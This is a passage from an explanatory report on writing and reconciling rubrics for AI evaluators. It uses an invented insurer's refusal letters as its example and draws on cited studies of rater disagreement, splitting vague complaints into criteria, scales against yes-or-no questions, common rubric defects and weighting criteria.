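| A real difference about what is good | Run the other tests first | The split remains, and each side can explain the other's verdict |

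The analyst can use the letters repeated in the last grading round to catch slips. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), in which people rated how similar two AI responses were, repeated some pairs after a long delay and in reverse order. It also included pairs of identical responses to check that people were paying attention.

The repeated letters give the analyst a benchmark. Two editors who share a standard and differ only through random slips should agree with each other about as often as each agrees with herself. Suppose each repeats 90% of her own verdicts. If they agree with each other on 88% of letters, slips could explain nearly all of the disagreement. If they agree on only 70%, slips alone don't explain it. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people's scores had an average correlation of 0.79 with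 their own earlier scores and about 0.67 with other people's, so inconsistency within each person explained only part of the disagreement.

A person can change their verdict on a case because the case is ambiguous, not just because they were careless. *MultiOrg* (2024), a set of microscope images that two people labeled more than once, treats differences between one person's labels for the same image as a sign of either errors or ambiguous material. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same biopsy twice repeated a diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time. We can't tell how many of the disagreements between HealthBench's physicians come from this kind of inconsistency, because no physician judged the same case twice.

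The repeated letters should include some on which the editors agreed. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored a set of texts, including many on which their first scores had been far apart. Large gaps tend to shrink on a second attempt by chance alone, so better agreement on those texts would prove little. But scores also changed on texts where the annotators had originally agreed. The annotators' second scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, more strongly than either annotator's did with their own first scores, so both had apparently changed how they scored in similar ways.

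An ambiguous criterion causes disagreement no matter who applies it. In *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023), different groups of raters repeated a labeling task with three answer options, and "Fit & Aspect" had lower agreement than the other two every time. That label joins two subjects, so splitting it is an obvious option. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), two reviewers labeled 32 records of AI agents working on software, and many of their disagreements were about whether to write "not observed" or "unknown". Adding a sentence that defines the two labels would probably help more than debating the records.

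People may also share an interpretation but differ over where to draw the line. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), a second coder checked the labels for 43 days of chatbot conversations and disagreed nine times, always on the stricter side. If slips were equally likely in both directions, all nine would go in the same direction about once in 256 tries. For disagreements like these, the definitions need borderline examples that show where the line falls.

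Rewording criteria won't remove all disagreement, however. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed more over criteria with evaluative wording, but wording and length together explained only about 1% of the variation in whether they disagreed.

Missing information mattered more. Other physicians had marked which HealthBench conversations lacked context or were ambiguously phrased, and which were uncertain because the medicine itself was unsettled. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing context or ambiguous phrasing, 13.4% of those where the medicine was unsettled, and 13.2% of those with no uncertainty. Even this explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Still, giving every editor the claim file is an easy way to fill in missing information. To test whether editors disagree because of their roles, the analyst can ask an editor in customer service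 to judge a letter as if she worked in the legal department. If she then reaches the lawyers' verdict, the two departments agree about the letter and differ only in what they are checking for.

The remaining disagreement may reflect a real difference about what is good. Nagar and colleagues found such a difference between surgeons and family physicians. One surgeon wanted the AI to list every possibility because "missing something is medical negligence". A family physician wanted the answer "given directly at the start" and thought it unwise to order so many tests when resources are limited. The study's own model gave answers nearly three times as long as GPT-5's. The surgeons preferred its answers to GPT-5's in 86% of comparisons, while the family physicians preferred them in only 48%.

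Nagar and colleagues consider both positions coherent and neither wrong. But the study had only two people per specialty and used different cases, so it can't show whether the disagreement comes from their values or their roles. A surgeon who moved to a family clinic might soon want shorter answers too. If so, the company needs a criterion for each setting and doesn't have to decide which specialty is right.

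### Where expert knowledge brings agreement

Whether more knowledge resolves a disagreement seems to depend on the field. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, studied this with three AI evaluators, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which scored writing by other models. Ordinarily all three used the same checklist. In the experiment, each one worked through four steps before giving a final score:

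1. It wrote down what it knew about the type of text, such as its conventions and common mistakes.
2. It named biases that might affect its judgment, such as being impressed by a confident tone.
3. It wrote a rubric for the task.
4. It scored each part of the rubric, citing evidence from the text.

The correlation between the evaluators' scores rose by 0.22 for education and 0.27 for academic writing, but fell by 0.06 for literature. Song and colleagues attribute the increases to professional standards in education and academic writing, on which informed judges can converge. They attribute the fall to judges finding more to disagree about when they know more about Gothic fiction.

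Agreement among the evaluators fell across all fields, which was not necessarily a bad sign. One text was a pitch for a tutoring company in China whose business the government had banned in 2021. With the ordinary checklist, the evaluators agreed because they had all missed the legal problem. Gemini gave the pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3. After the four steps, Claude identified the problem and lowered its score to 6.5, while Gemini still gave 9.9.

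The results are only suggestive. A fall of 0.06 is small, and without human verdicts we can't tell which scores were better. The figures for individual fields also fit poorly with the overall fall of 0.18 at the same setting, since no field is reported to have fallen by more than 0.06. Besides changing what the evaluators knew, the experiment replaced a shared checklist with separate rubrics. In another test, giving evaluators the same five headings more than doubled the correlation between their scores, even though each wrote its own criteria under them, so part of what looks like shared judgment comes from using the same format.

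This suggests that adding policy and complaints rules to the insurer's rubric should help settle whether a letter cites the right clause, but is less likely to settle how warm the letter should sound.

### Ways to decide

The simplest way to settle a disagreement is to give one person the final say. Husain, in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide based on work with more than 30 companies, recommends a "principal domain expert", such as a lawyer for a legal tool or the director of customer service for a support chatbot. One person gives more consistent verdicts than a group, and has a stake in the result. Husain warns developers against taking the role themselves or giving it to a manager for convenience. Willison (2024), in *Creating a LLM-as-a-Judge that drives business results*, also gives consistency as the reason to prefer one expert to many.

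But if the team chooses the wrong owner, an evaluator may match that owner almost perfectly and still pass much that the owner's colleagues would reject. METR's maintainers, for example, accepted only 68% of changes that their own projects had already merged. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* suggests having a second expert review a small part of the first expert's work and, if they disagree, fixing the rubric before labeling any more.

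In a discussion, the editors exchange written reasons, change their verdicts if they wish, and pass any remaining conflicts to an adjudicator, who rules on each one and explains why. This is the best way to find a fact that somebody missed. In *CUA-SWE*, adjudication of 110 conflicting labels changed 17 of the first reviewer's. The procedure takes time, though, and a junior editor may give way to a senior one without being persuaded. It helps if everyone commits to a verdict in writing beforehand and the most junior person speaks first.

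Requirements engineers have long had to reconcile customers who want incompatible things from the same software. In the 1990s Anthony Finkelstein, Bashar Nuseibeh and colleagues proposed recording each party's requirements separately, as a "viewpoint", and tolerating contradictions between viewpoints until there was a reason to resolve them. That way, vague wording in an early draft doesn't hide a conflict. Barry Boehm's WinWin method adds a procedure for negotiation, in which each party lists its "win conditions", or what it needs from the result. When conditions conflict, the conflict becomes an issue, anyone may propose options, and the parties close the issue by agreeing on one.

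Negotiation can produce a criterion that nobody had thought of, because people who demand opposite things may have compatible reasons. It can also produce a letter that includes something for every department and is far too long for the customer to read. A negotiated criterion may not match how any editor has worked in the past, so the analyst has to test it on real letters before calling it the company's norm.

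The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, replaces the meeting with anonymous rounds. Each expert answers a questionnaire and gives reasons. A coordinator circulates a summary without names, and the experts answer again until their answers stop changing or enough of them agree. Nobody has to contradict the boss in public, and experts in different offices can take part. However, the rounds may take weeks, and some people move toward the middle just to finish. The threshold for agreement, often around 75%, is a convention. When the rubric is for an AI evaluator, the experts should vote on actual letters as well as on proposed criteria.

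A majority vote works well for correcting occasional mistakes. If a letter has a correct verdict and each of five editors independently gets it wrong 20% of the time, the majority will be wrong only about 6% of the time. But when editors disagree about what is good, this calculation no longer applies because they have no shared correct verdict, and the result depends on which editors were invited to vote.

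The company can also keep separate rubrics for groups with different needs. The surgeons and family physicians could each have their own assistant, and neither would have to accept the other's idea of a good answer. But each rubric needs its own examples, tests and updates. Somebody must also decide which rubric applies to each piece of work, which is hard when both groups have to approve the same letter.

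Finally, the company can model each rater instead of choosing a single verdict. LLM-Rubric (Hashemi, Eisner et al., 2024) takes this approach. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to each rubric question. A small neural network then uses these probabilities to predict how a particular rater would answer. Some of the network's parameters are shared by all raters, and others are specific to each. In tests on conversations with AI assistants, it predicted raters' overall satisfaction on a four-point scale with a typical error of less than half a point, about half the error without the network.

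Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues published in 2022, makes the choice of judges explicit. The user specifies a jury, for instance by how many members come from each group. The system predicts how each juror would vote and combines the predicted votes. The juries that practitioners chose for detecting toxic comments changed 14% of the outcomes.

Such models keep information that is lost in a consensus. *Let's agree to disagree* (2019) found that a model trained only on consensus labels learned nothing about individual raters, while one trained on their separate labels could also identify raters who seemed inconsistent. But each editor must judge many letters, and the resulting model contains no rule that a new writer could read. The company could also keep using the model to predict an editor's opinions after the editor has left, which raises an employment question.

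### Five editors and one letter

Suppose the insurer refuses a claim for water damage because the leak was gradual, which the policy excludes, and because the customer reported it late. The letter mentions only the gradual leak. Three editors from customer service pass it because the customer can understand it at once. Two editors from the legal department fail it because they fear the company may find it harder to rely on late reporting if the customer appeals.

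A week later, each of the five gives the same verdicts as before. The draft criterion, "gives the reason for the refusal", is ambiguous, so the analyst changes it to "gives every reason on which the company relies". All five now agree that the letter fails the criterion, but the customer service editors say the criterion is wrong. Everyone has read the claim file, so missing information doesn't explain the disagreement. When the analyst asks the customer service editors to judge the letter as lawyers would, they fail it too, so the two departments are protecting different interests.

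One letter isn't enough to establish this pattern. If every pair of the five editors were equally likely to be the dissenters, the pair would be the two lawyers one time in ten. The chance of that happening on all of three unrelated letters would be one in a thousand.

| Method | What it might write into the rubric |
|---|---|
| One owner, the head of customer service | The letter gives only the deciding reason |
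| Discussion, then a ruling by the head of claims | The letter gives every reason on which the company would rely in an appeal. The ruling and this letter go in as an example |
| Negotiation | The first paragraph gives the deciding reason. Any other reasons follow in a short list before the appeal instructions |
| Delphi with a 75% threshold | No criterion, if nobody changes sides. A person reviews letters with more than one ground for refusal |
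| Majority vote | The letter gives only the deciding reason |
| Separate rubrics | Ordinary letters give only the deciding reason. Letters about disputed claims give every reason |
| A model of each editor | No new criterion. The evaluator predicts three passes and two fails, and shows which department is likely to object |

An owner from the legal department would have written the opposite rule, and so would a majority of three lawyers and two customer service editors. The adjudicator could also have ruled either way, but the ruling includes a reason that others can challenge.

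Negotiation looks best here because the departments' aims are compatible. Customers need to find the main reason quickly, and the lawyers need the other reason to appear somewhere. A dispute over whether to apologize might be different. If the lawyers think any apology admits fault, a partial apology would satisfy neither department, and someone with authority over both would have to choose. Until then, the evaluator should send disputed letters to a person, because a confident pass or fail would hide that the company has no settled norm.

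### Whose norm gets recorded

The results of all these methods depend on who takes part. A panel of senior editors will record what senior editors want, including what they would like to believe about their own practice. Junior writers know a different part of the norm because they receive the corrections, and they see when one editor removes a phrase that another put in. Nagar and colleagues included one senior and one junior physician in each specialty, but their anonymous labels don't show which surgeon rewrote so many criteria. A senior surgeon's 63 changes might be corrections of the norm, while a junior's might show what they were still learning to look for.

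Customers don't set the insurer's norm, but they can show whether a letter works. Husain advises companies that rely on their leaders' judgment to check it regularly against user feedback. Satisfaction scores are a poor guide to refusal letters, but the company could ask a few people to read one and say what the insurer decided, why, and what they can do next. If readers can't find the appeal instructions, the editors' agreement is weak evidence that the letter is clear. Lay people may also think of clarity sooner than experts do, as they did in Szymanski and colleagues' study.

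If the insurer saves only the final verdict, it loses the record of any disagreement. In HealthBench, 94% of cases have exactly two graders, so a disagreement is usually a tie, and choosing either label as "correct" would be arbitrary. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping every verdict to distinguish an evaluator that makes a mistake from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. The insurer can do the same by storing each editor's verdict, department and reason next to the criterion. If the lawyers' objection later comes up in an appeal, the insurer will know which criterion to reconsider.

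This record matters even more when others adopt the rubric. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 41,180 HealthBench criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with search results. Physicians had written most of the criteria for particular conversations with a chatbot. A search summary and a chatbot might reasonably differ on when to send someone to a doctor, and one of the paper's analyses leaves out criteria about seeking care.

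*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians gave no clear rationale for ranking one point above another, and derives its own criteria from published medical guidelines. This makes the source of the criteria easier to check, although the committees that wrote the guidelines also had to settle disagreements. The insurer can use the same approach for rules on complaints and appeals, but no published guideline covers how its letters should sound.

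## Writing criteria that an AI evaluator can decide

When an editor returns a letter with the remark "this doesn't sound like us", the writer can ask what she means, but an AI evaluator given that remark as a criterion has to guess. Someone must turn the remark into questions that a model can answer from the letter and the claim file, without losing what the editor objected to. Two companies that sell software for writing clinical notes have tried this with thousands of doctors' complaints, and they handled the vague ones in opposite ways.

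### Dropping vague complaints

The software listens to a medical visit and drafts the note. A note usually has sections for the patient's history, the physical exam, the test results, and the assessment and plan, which gives the diagnosis and treatment. Clinicians can rate each note from one to five stars and add a comment.

For Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *From Feedback to Checklists*, the raw material was about 7,700 comments on the assessment and plan from users of one such product, made by the company Abridge. GPT-4o turned the comments into 97 yes-or-no questions, which the researchers then reduced:

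1. They merged questions with nearly the same meaning, and dropped those that did not apply to every visit or that required reading another section. This left 50.
2. They tested whether a model could enforce each question. Another model took ten notes that met the criterion and rewrote them so that they no longer did. If the evaluator noticed fewer than 70% of the rewrites, the question was out. This left 40.
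3. They chose the 25 questions that best covered the comments with little overlap.

Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026), in *Objectify, Don't Delete*, describe the same work but give the last two counts as 36 and 20.

The checklist did better than ten questions that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any comments. In 109 pairs of notes, the notes that experts preferred scored significantly higher on the checklist, but not on GPT-4o's questions. The checklist also predicted whether a comment came with one star or five with 70% accuracy, compared with 62% for GPT-4o's questions, which is no better than always guessing one star. The prediction used only which questions each comment touched on, so it shows that the checklist covers what clinicians care about but doesn't test whether a model can find those faults in a note.

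The enforceability test has a gap too, because it never measures false alarms. It takes notes that meet the criterion, damages them, and counts how often the evaluator notices the damage. A question that leads the evaluator to reject most good notes could still pass.

### Splitting them instead

Gupta and colleagues, who work at a rival company, Suki AI, argue that such filters remove the complaints clinicians make most often. They sorted a year of feedback from 480 dissatisfied users. Composite complaints, mainly about content in the wrong section, made up 14.3%. A model could judge another 14.4% directly or with an extra tool. A filter that removes the composite complaints and keeps most of the others discards about half of the reported defects.

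That estimate is shaky because the sorting relied on keywords and left 64.5% of the complaints unclassified, and because nobody ran the filter on Suki's data. The checklist that Zhou and colleagues published still includes a question about conclusions misplaced in the history, and a plainly composite question about whether the section is "clear, concise, and free of redundancy". Of the three discarded questions that Gupta and colleagues use as examples, only one failed the enforceability test. The other two broke the rules that a question must apply to every visit and require reading only one section. Still, a company that drops a common complaint cannot measure whether the problem is improving, so it is worth trying to split the complaint first.

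Gupta and colleagues begin by setting aside complaints about the software itself and those that need outside information, such as billing codes. They then rewrite the rest with four operations, which they call objectification. Their main example is the complaint that content is in the wrong section:

1. Logical decomposition breaks the complaint into its possible components. If a sentence is in the wrong section, the right section either contains the same information, which makes the sentence a duplicate, or lacks it, which makes it an omission as well.
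2. Directional splitting asks where the content belongs and where it ended up. A plan in the history and a test result in the physical exam become different questions with different rules. A firm diagnosis in the history is a fault, for example, but the patient's own account of symptoms is not.
3. Scope restriction limits where a question applies. Redundancy counts only within one section, because reviewers were inconsistent about repetition across sections and the directional questions already cover it.
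4. Preference parameterization separates taste from error. Some clinicians want the plan in the history, and the evaluator should treat that as a user's setting rather than a defect.

Each question goes to the model in its own call. The model quotes the relevant text before classifying it, and judges individual sentences or facts instead of the whole note.

### What the split questions found

To test the questions, Gupta and colleagues took 40 expert-written notes from the public ACI-bench collection and planted one defect at a time. Four kinds of defect involved misplaced content, with 126 examples in all. One evaluator, given only the original complaint, "Content is in the wrong section of the note," found all 126, compared with 109 found using the split questions.

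But the broad question also flagged 28 of the 40 notes that nobody had altered. An evaluator that objects to nearly everything will catch every defect, so a fair score has to count false alarms as well. Youden's J does this:

J = recall − false-positive rate

Recall is the share of real defects that the evaluator finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean notes that it flags. J is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that flags clean and defective notes equally often. For the broad question,

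J = 126/126 − 28/40 = 1.00 − 0.70 = 0.30

The split questions scored a J of 0.72, which covers only three of the four kinds of defect. They found 15 of 28, 40 of 40 and 27 of 30 examples, or 84% overall, so a J of 0.72 implies that each question flagged roughly one clean note in ten. The 15 of 28 result was low because a program stopped reading at a certain heading. Without that program, the same question found all 28.

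Most of the improvement from 0.30 to 0.72 came from more detailed prompts rather than from splitting the question. The split questions had longer instructions, including lists of what each section may contain. When the researchers gave the broad question equally detailed instructions and the same three examples, its score rose to 0.62 with the same model. The table shows J for all three models in this fairer comparison.

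| Model | Split questions, scored one by one | One broad question | Split questions, flagging a note if any of them objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

Splitting the question still helps when the aim is to find out what is wrong. The broad question is better for deciding whether a note needs attention at all, because the false alarms from several questions add up. With Gemini, each split question flagged 18% of clean notes on average, but 47% of clean notes had at least one flag. The four separate calls also cost $24.71 per 1,000 notes, about four times the $5.90 for a single call.

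The choice of split also matters. Gupta and colleagues tried sorting misplaced content by type (such as any treatment decision outside the plan) instead of by pairs of sections. The evaluator still found about 90% of the planted defects, but on Gemini it flagged an average of 67% of clean notes, and J fell to 0.24.

Planted defects are easier to find than real ones. Clinicians had marked 46 misplaced sentences in the original notes. The split questions found about 6 of them (a recall of 0.13), and about a quarter of their flags were right (a precision of 0.24). The clinicians' most common objection, which applied to 32 sentences, was that a plan belonged in the assessment. The split questions could not detect this error because they treat the assessment and plan as a single section. Gupta and colleagues say that comparing the questions with the clinicians' marks tests the wrong thing. The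 result is still a serious warning for a company trying to record a norm, because the questions were all precisely worded and together missed most of what the clinicians meant.

Defects were also only weakly linked to overall satisfaction. Across 1,446 notes from daily use, the average defect rate had a correlation of −0.15 with the star rating. Complaints didn't match the questions written for them either. The rate of plans in the history was 10.9% in notes where a clinician had complained about misplaced content, compared with 10.2% in other notes. Ratings are optional and may reflect many things besides these defects, but a company can't assume that its split criteria together measure what users want.

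### From an editor's remark to five criteria

The following example is invented. A claims handler at the insurer drafts this letter:

> Re: Policy 4471. Dear Customer, We are sorry that, after a thorough review by our specialist team, we have declined your claim under exclusion 7(b), gradual deterioration. You may appeal within eight weeks.

The senior editor returns it with the comment "This doesn't sound like us." The analyst asks what she would change, and she says, "It's cold. It could have gone to anybody. It's all about how careful we've been, and then it slams the door. It says sorry twice. Who says 'pursuant to'? I'd write 'I', not 'we'. And 7(b) is last year's number, and the logo's too big."

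Some of the editor's remarks don't belong in a style rubric. The logo comes from the template, so the handler can't fix it. The clause number is a fact to check against the policy. The other editors accept both "I" and "we", so the analyst records "I" as a setting for letters that this editor signs. When the analyst asks what makes the letter "cold", the editor repeats three of her other remarks, so "cold" doesn't need its own criterion. That leaves five remarks to turn into criteria.

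| | Remark | Criterion | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "It could have gone to anybody" | Does the explanation mention something that happened in this customer's case? | The sentences that explain the refusal. Names, dates, sums and policy numbers don't count |
| 2 | "How careful we've been" | Does the letter avoid praising the company's own work? | The whole letter. The findings of an inspection aren't praise |
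| 3 | "It slams the door" | Does the letter name evidence that could change the decision? | The whole letter except the standard paragraph on appeals |
| 4 | "It says sorry twice" | Does the letter apologize for the decision at most once? | Any use of "sorry", "regret" or "apologize". Sympathy for the customer's loss doesn't count |
| 5 | "Who says 'pursuant to'?" | Does the letter avoid or explain every term on the company's list of legal and insurance language? | The whole letter except direct quotations from the policy |

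The analyst then asks for a case on each side of the line, an exception, and the reason for the rule.

| | Passes | Fails | Exception | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The pipe behind your dishwasher had been leaking for months." | "The damage falls under an exclusion." | Medical details, if someone other than the patient will read the letter | Customers should see that somebody read their claim |
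| 2 | "Our engineer found limescale on the pipe." | "Our specialist team carried out a thorough review." | The customer has complained about how the company handled the claim | Self-praise sounds defensive |
| 3 | "If a plumber can confirm that the pipe burst suddenly, please send us the report." | "You may appeal within eight weeks." | No evidence could help, for instance because the policy had already ended | Customers can then judge whether an appeal is worthwhile |
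| 4 | "I'm sorry to give you this news," and no other apology | "We regret to inform you" and later "We apologize for any disappointment" | A separate apology for the company's own mistake, such as a delay | Repeated apologies sound automatic |
| 5 | "Gradual deterioration, which means damage that builds up over time" | "Pursuant to exclusion 7(b)" | Letters to solicitors | Nobody should have to ring up to find out what a letter means |

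The scope and exceptions probably prevent many false flags. In the clinical study, the broad question raised 64 flags on clean notes, and half of them concerned content that the split questions explicitly allow in the history. Without a list of allowed content, the model had used its own standard for a proper note. Exceptions also require a third answer, "does not apply". Zhou and colleagues ruled that answer out to keep scoring simple, and acknowledge that this excluded some useful questions.

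The reason for the rule helps the evaluator judge cases that the examples don't cover. For instance, a letter might mention that the company's engineer has won awards, which sounds just as defensive as a claim about how the case was handled. The editor should supply the reason, because a model that supplies its own may stretch the rule, as happened with the code review rules at GA technologies.

An ordinary program could partly check the last two criteria by searching for words, but it would need a complete list. One of Suki's checks looked for uncapitalized drug brand names and found only 13 of 19 planted errors because its list lacked six of the names.

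The analyst should also try to write a bad letter that meets all five criteria, such as "The pipe behind your dishwasher leaked for months and you ignored it. We won't pay. If a plumber disagrees, send us the report." This letter is specific, identifies the evidence that would help, and contains no praise, apology or jargon, but the editor would never send it. When the analyst asks why, she says that it blames the customer, which gives the analyst a sixth criterion. Other letters would probably reveal a seventh. It therefore makes sense to keep the broad question, "Would our editors send this?", alongside the specific ones, with a set of approved and rejected letters for comparison. If a letter passes the specific questions but fails the broad one, a person should read it. This follows the clinical results, in which the broad question was better at detecting a fault and the split questions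 were better at locating it.

### How this differs from a house style guide

Many organizations already have a style guide, but they can't simply give it to the evaluator, because published guides usually mix instructions that a model can check with descriptions that it can't. The British government's guidance for GOV.UK, for example, lists words that writers should avoid, such as "utilise", and a company could put a list like that into the fifth criterion. The software company Mailchimp describes its voice as plainspoken and its humor as dry. That may help a new writer who can read old newsletters and ask colleagues, but an evaluator would still have to decide how dry the humor must be to pass.

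Guides also tend to leave out exceptions, since an experienced writer will know that a joke doesn't belong in a letter about a death. But they often contain pairs of good and bad sentences, which are worth collecting, and their descriptions of voice are a starting point for laddering.

### Yes-or-no questions and scales

All five criteria have yes-or-no answers. Zhou and colleagues prefer this format because a scale adds ambiguity for both people and models. Two editors who each give a letter three out of five for warmth may mean different things by that score.

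The evidence is less clear. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset in which experts had judged how well AI outputs followed instructions. The experts scored each output from 1 to 5 overall and answered yes-or-no questions about each part of the instruction. Two models did the same. The table shows each model's agreement with the experts, measured by Kendall's tau, which compares how two judges rank pairs of outputs. A tau of 1 means the judges rank the outputs in the same order, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

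| Task for the model | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One score from 1 to 5 | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| One score from 1 to 5, with three examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Yes-or-no questions, each in its own call | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Yes-or-no questions, all in one call | 0.167 | 0.166 |

The overall scores matched the experts slightly better than the yes-or-no answers did, but the rows use different sets of human verdicts, so this doesn't show that scales are better. Agreement dropped much more in the last row, where the models answered all the questions at once and leaned heavily toward "yes". On student essays, asking about each criterion separately also usually helped, though by much less. Both models are old, and newer ones may handle a batch of questions better. The insurer can find out by running the same fifty letters with the questions asked together and then separately.

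Splitting an overall judgment into separate criteria seemed to help most when that judgment was complicated. On one set of essays, where the overall rubric asked graders to weigh many things together, GPT-4o agreed with people more closely on most of the separate criteria than on the overall score. On two sets with simpler overall rubrics, it agreed with people no more closely on most of the separate criteria than on the overall score.

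A scale is useful when editors actually distinguish several levels and can describe each one. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for revising text with rubrics of three to six levels. In its sample rubric, a draft scores three out of five for "brand alignment". The writer learns something from that score only if the rubric explains what would earn a four. For refusal letters, three levels might be "blames the customer", "states the facts without acknowledging their effect" and "acknowledges the effect on the customer". Each boundary is then a yes-or-no question, which the analyst can test like the others.

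### General and case-specific criteria

The five criteria apply to every refusal letter, so the company can write them once and compare scores across writers and months. But the evaluator can't use them to check whether a particular letter mentions the fact that decided the claim. For that, it needs a list written for the case. *Consultation Checklists* (2022) describes an early version of this idea for medical notes. Each consultation had its own checklist, written before anyone judged a note, and people who used the checklists reached good agreement.

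Case-specific criteria are more exact, but somebody has to write new ones for each case, and letters graded against different lists are hard to compare. Gupta and colleagues combine the approaches. A model first extracts the facts from the conversation, and the evaluator then asks the same question about each one: does the note wrongly leave it out? Because the questions cover only facts that came up, this also avoids questions that don't apply, such as one about chronic conditions for a patient who has none. For the insurer, a model could list the grounds for refusal in the claim file, and the evaluator could check whether the letter gives each one.

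### Reference answers and examples

The list of grounds for refusal works like an answer key, and a key may matter more than the criteria around it. Lin (2026) tested this in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, using questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered the questions and graded the answers, each at three levels of reasoning effort. For twelve questions, Lin then removed parts of the marking scheme and had the models grade the same answers again.

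Reliability here is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between answers rather than between judges. It was 0.880 with the full marking scheme and 0.888 with the official answer alone, so removing the criteria made no measurable difference. When the judges had neither, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by about 7% of full marks. Reliability stayed high on a mathematics question, presumably because the judges could work out the answer, but was much lower on questions whose answers they could check only against the key.

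This result is weak evidence about a house style. Only five of the twelve questions clearly separated the writers. Three of the other seven were essays with no official answer. These essays are the closest match to the insurer's letters, and the judges gave all six writers nearly the same marks on them, whatever guidance they had. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. The study can't show which, because no human marked the essays.

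A refusal letter also has no single correct version. If the evaluator compares each letter with one approved letter, it may penalize harmless differences and miss serious faults. Gupta and colleagues show that ROUGE, a common measure of the words two texts share, can miss such faults. When they moved a sentence from the plan into the history, the score didn't change, because every word was still there.

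The insurer should therefore supply the correct answer where one exists, such as the clause, the appeal deadline and the grounds for refusal. For voice, it should supply several varied, approved letters as examples of how to apply a criterion, not texts to match. Huynh and colleagues found that examples don't always help. With GPT-4o, adding scored essays and background to the separate criteria raised agreement on every criterion, for instance from 0.452 to 0.554 for word choice. With Llama, the same additions lowered it from 0.547 to 0.507. Examples made almost no difference to GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers about following instructions, where they came from other tasks. Refusal letters are thus better examples than the company's best marketing.

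### Common defects in rubrics

Criteria can have flaws even when each one sounds sensible. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the problems that experts found in 85 rubrics into nine types. The examples below are invented for the insurer.

| Defect | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The tone is appropriate" | Describe what an appropriate letter does, with examples |
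| Ungrounded verification | "The clause is correct", when the evaluator has no copy of the policy | Supply the policy |
| Composite criterion | "The letter is clear and sympathetic" | Ask two questions |
| Missing criterion | Nothing about blaming the customer | Add a question |
| Rigidity | "The letter opens with 'I'm sorry'" | Accept other openings that do the same job |
| Redundancy | "Uses plain words" and "is easy to understand" | Remove one and see whether any verdict changes |
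| Hackability | "Mentions at least three facts about the claim" | Require facts that explain the refusal |
| Misalignment | "Persuades the customer not to appeal" | Return to the purpose of the letter |
| Miscalibrated weights | The date format earns more points than the reason for refusal | Compare the points with what editors consider essential |

Fixing one defect in a criterion can cause another. Replacing "warm" with an exact opening sentence removes the subjective language but makes the rubric rigid. Splitting a composite criterion too finely can penalize the same fault twice.

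Aich and colleagues found that asking a model to find these defects works poorly. They planted eight of the types in 60 expert-written rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the defect in each, if there was one. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognized only 18% of the intact rubrics as sound. It missed every case of ungrounded verification, perhaps because a demand for correct facts looks reasonable to a reader who doesn't have to check them.

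A statistical classifier identified 75% of the planted defects from measurements such as how relevant each criterion was to the task. But it compared each damaged rubric with the intact original, which a company writing its first rubric doesn't have. The measurements can also mislead. Merging several criteria into one raised the average relevance score, so a tool designed to maximize relevance would favor composite criteria. Ten of 48 expert rubrics seemed to give more weight to less essential criteria, but five experts simulated by GPT-5.5 decided which criteria were essential.

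Models may be more useful for advising people who are writing rubrics. Bai and colleagues gave people a tool that grades their draft against a "rubric-of-rubrics" and suggests changes. In an experiment with 36 participants, those who used it wrote better rubrics than those who used simpler tools, though a language model did most of the scoring.

Gupta and colleagues had a single clinician rewrite the complaints and did not measure whether someone else would have split them the same way. The insurer could also check its own criteria by having two analysts separately write criteria from the same remarks, then running both sets on the same letters. Where the verdicts differ, the editor can say which analyst understood her.

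## Weighing criteria and settling conflicts between them

Even when an evaluator answers every criterion correctly, someone still has to turn the answers into a decision. This is easy if one letter does better than another on some criteria and worse on none. More often, each letter is better on different criteria, and much of an editor's skill is knowing which ones matter more. She will accept a clumsy sentence if the letter tells the customer what to do next, but good style doesn't make up for a wrong clause. A list of criteria leaves this knowledge out, so an AI evaluator that has only the list must either withhold a verdict or supply its own rule.

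### Silent value completion

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the term "silent value completion" for picking a winner without stating the assumption the choice depends on. In their example, someone asks how to get to a campus, and the answers are judged on four criteria. Answer A passes only two, by naming two ways to travel and mentioning the cost. Answer B passes only the other two, by recommending one way and using no more than 12 words. If A's two criteria count for 0.35 each and B's for 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are reversed, B wins by the same margin. The rubric allows both weightings, so it doesn't determine a winner.

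To state this generally, let x be +1 for a criterion that favors A, −1 for one that favors B and 0 for a tie, and let w be the criterion's weight. Then

A's lead = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The rubric supports A only if A leads under every set of weights the rubric allows. If the weights can be any positive numbers, A must be better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Economists call this Pareto dominance.

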